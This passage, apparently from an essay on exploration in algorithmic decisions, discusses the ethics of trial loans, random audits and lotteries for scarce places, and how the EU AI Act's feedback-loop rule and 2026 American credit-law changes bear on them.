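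A lender can set money aside to cover bad trial loans, but nothing a court learns from releasing a defendant will compensate the victim of a violent crime. Detention also does serious harm. In the earlier example of two judges, most of the defendants whom only the lenient judge released came back to court, so the strict judge would have jailed them unnecessarily. The best argument for releasing such people is that the state lacks good grounds to jail them, which would be true even if the court learned nothing from their release.

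The decision to audit someone or send police reveals the outcome, but it also imposes a burden. People whom the rule wrongly leaves alone benefit from its mistake, while residents of an over-patrolled district are harmed by it. If the number of audits or patrols is fixed, exploration shifts some of the burden to other people. The IRS's random audits affect only about one in 10,000 individual returns each year, but each audit is unusually thorough. A patrol car driving down a randomly chosen street burdens residents far less than a random search would.

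### Objections from research ethics

Medical researchers have faced this kind of problem for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* centers on when researchers may expose participants to risk for the benefit of others. The standard American answer starts from the Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979) and its principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

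In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply these principles to "autonomous experimentation", in which an AI system experiments on its users by itself. They interpret the principles as protecting users' autonomy, keeping their risk low and distributing it fairly. They also warn that some common safeguards may be hard to apply to such systems. One likely reason is that ethics committees review studies with a written plan and an end date. A decision rule that explores may have neither, because each applicant's chance of acceptance can depend on how earlier applicants turned out.

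One objection is that exploration uses people as a means to information. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* recounts the theologian Hans Jonas's view that any experiment on a person risks treating them as a thing. But Kantian ethics forbids treating people *merely* as means, and a bank that makes a trial loan learns from the borrower while also giving them the loan they asked for. This defense doesn't cover a random audit, because the taxpayer gets nothing in return. Random audits have to be defended more like jury duty, on the grounds that everyone benefits from the system and runs a small risk of having to serve it.

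The reply is also weaker when the bank knows the odds and the borrower doesn't. If the bank expects only 45% of such borrowers to repay and doesn't tell them, they have not knowingly accepted the risk. The bank could tell them, or make the first loan smaller. At a predicted repayment chance of 60% and a cutoff of 70%, a loan one-fifth the usual size reduces the expected loss from 0.1 units to 0.02, and a borrower who defaults owes much less. The bank also learns less from a smaller loan, because someone who can repay 200 may not be able to repay 1,000.

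Another objection is that a lottery treats similar cases differently. If two applicants both have a predicted 60% chance of repaying and only one gets a loan, the other can reasonably ask why. The best reply is that a fixed cutoff would have refused both, so the lottery helps one and leaves the other no worse off. This reply works only for rules that explore through extra acceptances, such as the semi-logistic rule. It also requires spare capacity, since an employer with ten vacancies cannot hire an eleventh person as an experiment.

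Rules that favor uncertain cases are harder to defend. In the earlier comparison of methods, the upper-confidence-bound rule accepted everyone in a group with ten past loans and nobody in a second group with a hundred, although the second group's expected repayment rate was slightly higher. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes research on "meritocratic fairness", which requires that nobody lose out to a less qualified applicant. Members of the second group could complain on that basis. The bank could answer that it doesn't know which group is better, but is fairly sure the second one is unprofitable.

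### Those who take the risk and those who benefit

Raghavan and colleagues treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since a system designed only to serve the current user would choose whatever looks best for them. They show that one group can also impose such a burden on another. In one of their examples, a standard optimistic algorithm causes a minority only a fixed total loss when it serves the minority alone. When it also serves the majority, the minority's loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions. After a slight change to the example, the minority instead does better with the majority present. They prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results.

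They also prove that the harm nearly disappears under a greedy algorithm if people's features vary enough. Like the earlier results on varied applicants, this does little to help someone a lender has excluded.

In lending, the people who take the risk are different from those who benefit, though they usually belong to the same group. The ten-loan trial described earlier usually ends with two members of the group in default and the bank again refusing everyone like them, although the borrowers who repaid would at least have had the use of the money.

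A cap on bad loans, like the one Keswani and colleagues propose, limits how many people can default as well as how much the lender can lose. It does not compensate those who do default. A lender could write off trial borrowers' debts or keep their defaults out of credit bureau files, although other lenders would then have less accurate records.

When several groups could supply the same information, the lender must also choose among them. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some groups may carry more than their share of this burden. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) propose dividing it with a method John Nash devised for bargaining. Each group's gain is how much less it loses than it would by learning alone, and the method maximizes the product of these gains.

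Suppose two groups would each lose 10 units if they learned separately. One plan puts all the exploration on the first group, which loses 10 while the second loses nothing. Compared with learning separately, the groups gain 0 and 10, and the product of their gains is 0. Under another plan, each group loses 6, so each gains 4 and the product is 16. Nash's method selects the second plan, even though its total loss is 12 rather than 10.

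### Consent and the dislike of experiments

The South African applicants did not know about the lottery, but they could turn down a loan, which gave them some protection. The neighbors of a released defendant cannot refuse the risk, and an audit program that required taxpayers' consent would miss the people most worth auditing. Lenders could easily say on the application form that they approve some applications partly at random. People who object could then apply elsewhere, though the notice might also attract applicants who expect an ordinary lender to refuse them.

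Many people seem to dislike experiments as such. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), each participant read about a leader who adopted policy A for everyone, adopted policy B for everyone, or randomly assigned people to A or B to see which worked better. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy, even when they had no reason to prefer A or B.

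Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the original study's statistics. Suppose 20% of people dislike policy A and a different 20% dislike policy B. Each policy has 80% support, but 40% of people have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the aversion to experiments disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, of the original nine. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had the same people judge both policies and the experiment, and found that some who approved of both policies still objected to the experiment. So the dislike appears to be real, though the original comparison probably exaggerated it.

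J-PAL's *Ethical conduct of randomized evaluations*, guidance from a research network that runs field trials, warns that a random draw can look unfair to the staff who carry it out, even after an ethics committee has approved it. An institution that explores therefore has to explain the lottery to its staff as well as its applicants, and keep staff from overriding it.

Meyer (2015) answers the objectors in a post for the Petrie-Flom Center. She argues that people see risk and unequal power in an experiment but overlook both when someone in authority imposes an untested policy on everyone, which she calls the "A/B illusion". In slides for a later talk, Meyer (2019) adds that organizations such as health systems, schools and employers often have a duty to find out what their policies do.

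A fixed cutoff is an untested choice about everyone below it, so refusing to explore is not neutral. But exploring is not necessarily as safe. A refusal leaves an applicant without a loan, while a bad loan can leave them with new debt. In bail decisions, people below the cutoff are usually jailed, so the comparison favors trying release.

### Allotting scarce places by lot

Some philosophers defend lotteries for reasons unrelated to learning. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good when fairness gives a reason for them to receive it, for instance because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, they should have equal chances of getting it. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient with an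 only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he favors a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

If two patients have survival chances of 51% and 49%, and these numbers measure their claims to a kidney, a fixed ranking always gives it to the first. A weighted lottery gives it to the second 49% of the time, which lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point on average.

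Jain and colleagues also argue that because a model's scores are uncertain, a strict ranking treats small differences as if they were real. They add that lotteries protect people from the repeated rejections that shared models can cause. Someone just below the cutoff at three employers that use the same scores would be rejected by all three, but if each employer independently gave that person a 50% chance, the probability of three rejections would fall to one in eight.

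The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and another 1%, it would be wrong to let the second win. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. With 250 places and 1,000 applicants, an institution might admit the top 125 outright and fill the other 125 places by lottery from the next 250 applicants.

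A test of a partial lottery used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. The aim was to help that 44%, with places for a quarter of all the people in the records. Choosing those with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. The partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, or about two places in 250.

Another version retrained the model on random parts of the data. People selected by all the retrained models got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while an equally large lottery around the cutoff lowered it by 0.6 points.

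The losses are small partly because the model ranked people in the middle poorly. That supports the lottery, but it also supports looking for better information first. An employer unsure about 250 candidates could give them a short work sample instead of drawing lots. Like the exploration band described earlier, the partial lottery also leaves out a group that the model badly underrates. The argument doesn't transfer easily to loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed and a private lender probably doesn't owe applicants a chance of getting one.

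Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because, they argue, a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case, not by weighing defendants' competing claims to a limited supply of freedom. They also argue that disagreement among human officials cannot replace a planned lottery, because prejudice tends to concentrate unfavorable decisions on the same groups.

### The European rule on feedback loops

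Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

This duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scorecard for years without having to comply.

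It is also unclear which systems the provision covers. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret it as aimed at systems that learn continuously. Models that developers retrain offline may instead fall under the article's general requirement of consistent performance. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* seems to interpret the provision more broadly, giving the example of a hiring system that is later trained on its own recommendations.

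The wording fits predictive policing better than lending, because patrols add crimes to the record, so the output plainly influences the input. A wrong rejection also influences the input, by keeping a repayment out of the record, so a regulator could reasonably treat exploration as a way to comply. But a bank could also comply by never letting its model learn after release, which would break the loop but leave every wrong rejection uncorrected.

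The 2026 regulation also widens an exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies can use the exception before the 2027 deadline. A bank can learn from such data that it refuses most members of some group, but not whether those refusals are mistakes.

### American credit law

The main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. The regulation entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't just say that the score was too low. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons.

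A lottery that only adds acceptances fits fairly well with the duty to give reasons for refusals. Everyone it rejects was below the cutoff, and the lender can cite the debts or short credit history that put them there. A lottery that also rejects people above the cutoff is a problem because the real reason for those refusals is chance. Offering a smaller first loan usually requires a notice only if the applicant turns it down.

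Until 2026, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from the regulation and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize this kind of liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate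 law that applies to mortgages, does cover disparate impact.

The change weakens one incentive to explore. A bank that feared a disparate-impact claim had a reason to make trial loans to people it would otherwise refuse, because their repayment could show whether its cutoff was justified or needed correcting. If courts accept the CFPB's reading, a bank whose neutral cutoff excludes a whole group will face less legal risk from not knowing whether people in that group would repay.

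The CFPB also restricted special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders design credit for disadvantaged groups. Such a program would have been a natural legal basis for trial loans to a group that a lender had long refused. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, and for-profit lenders face further requirements. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer law center NCLC, concludes that the rule practically ends these programs at for-profit lenders.

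### When an uncertainty bonus favors a group

Suppose a lender adds a bonus to the scores of applicants from a racial group that has received few of its past loans. Two applicants who differ only in race could then get different decisions. The lender could argue that the bonus reflects its lack of data, would go to any group with few past loans, and shrinks as data accumulate. A refused applicant would answer that the decision still depended on race. The applicant probably has the better legal argument, because unequal treatment under American law generally depends on whether the trait changed the decision, and a good motive is seldom a defense. But courts do not appear to have ruled on a bonus of this kind.

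Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear whether a model that ranks applications counts as such a test. If it does, the version of Li and colleagues' exploring model that used race and gender would be hard to defend. The version without those features still selected a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, so an employer could get some of the benefit with much lower legal risk.

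A lender can likewise base its bonus on a thin credit file or an unusual job history, but a court could still find intentional discrimination if the lender chose those features to favor a racial group. The safest method legally is a lottery with equal odds for everyone below the cutoff, but it is an expensive way to learn about a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the rejected applicants, a lender needs about 10,000 trial loans to get 500 from that group. At an average loss of 0.2 units per loan, this costs 2,000 units, compared with 100 if the lender could select the group directly.
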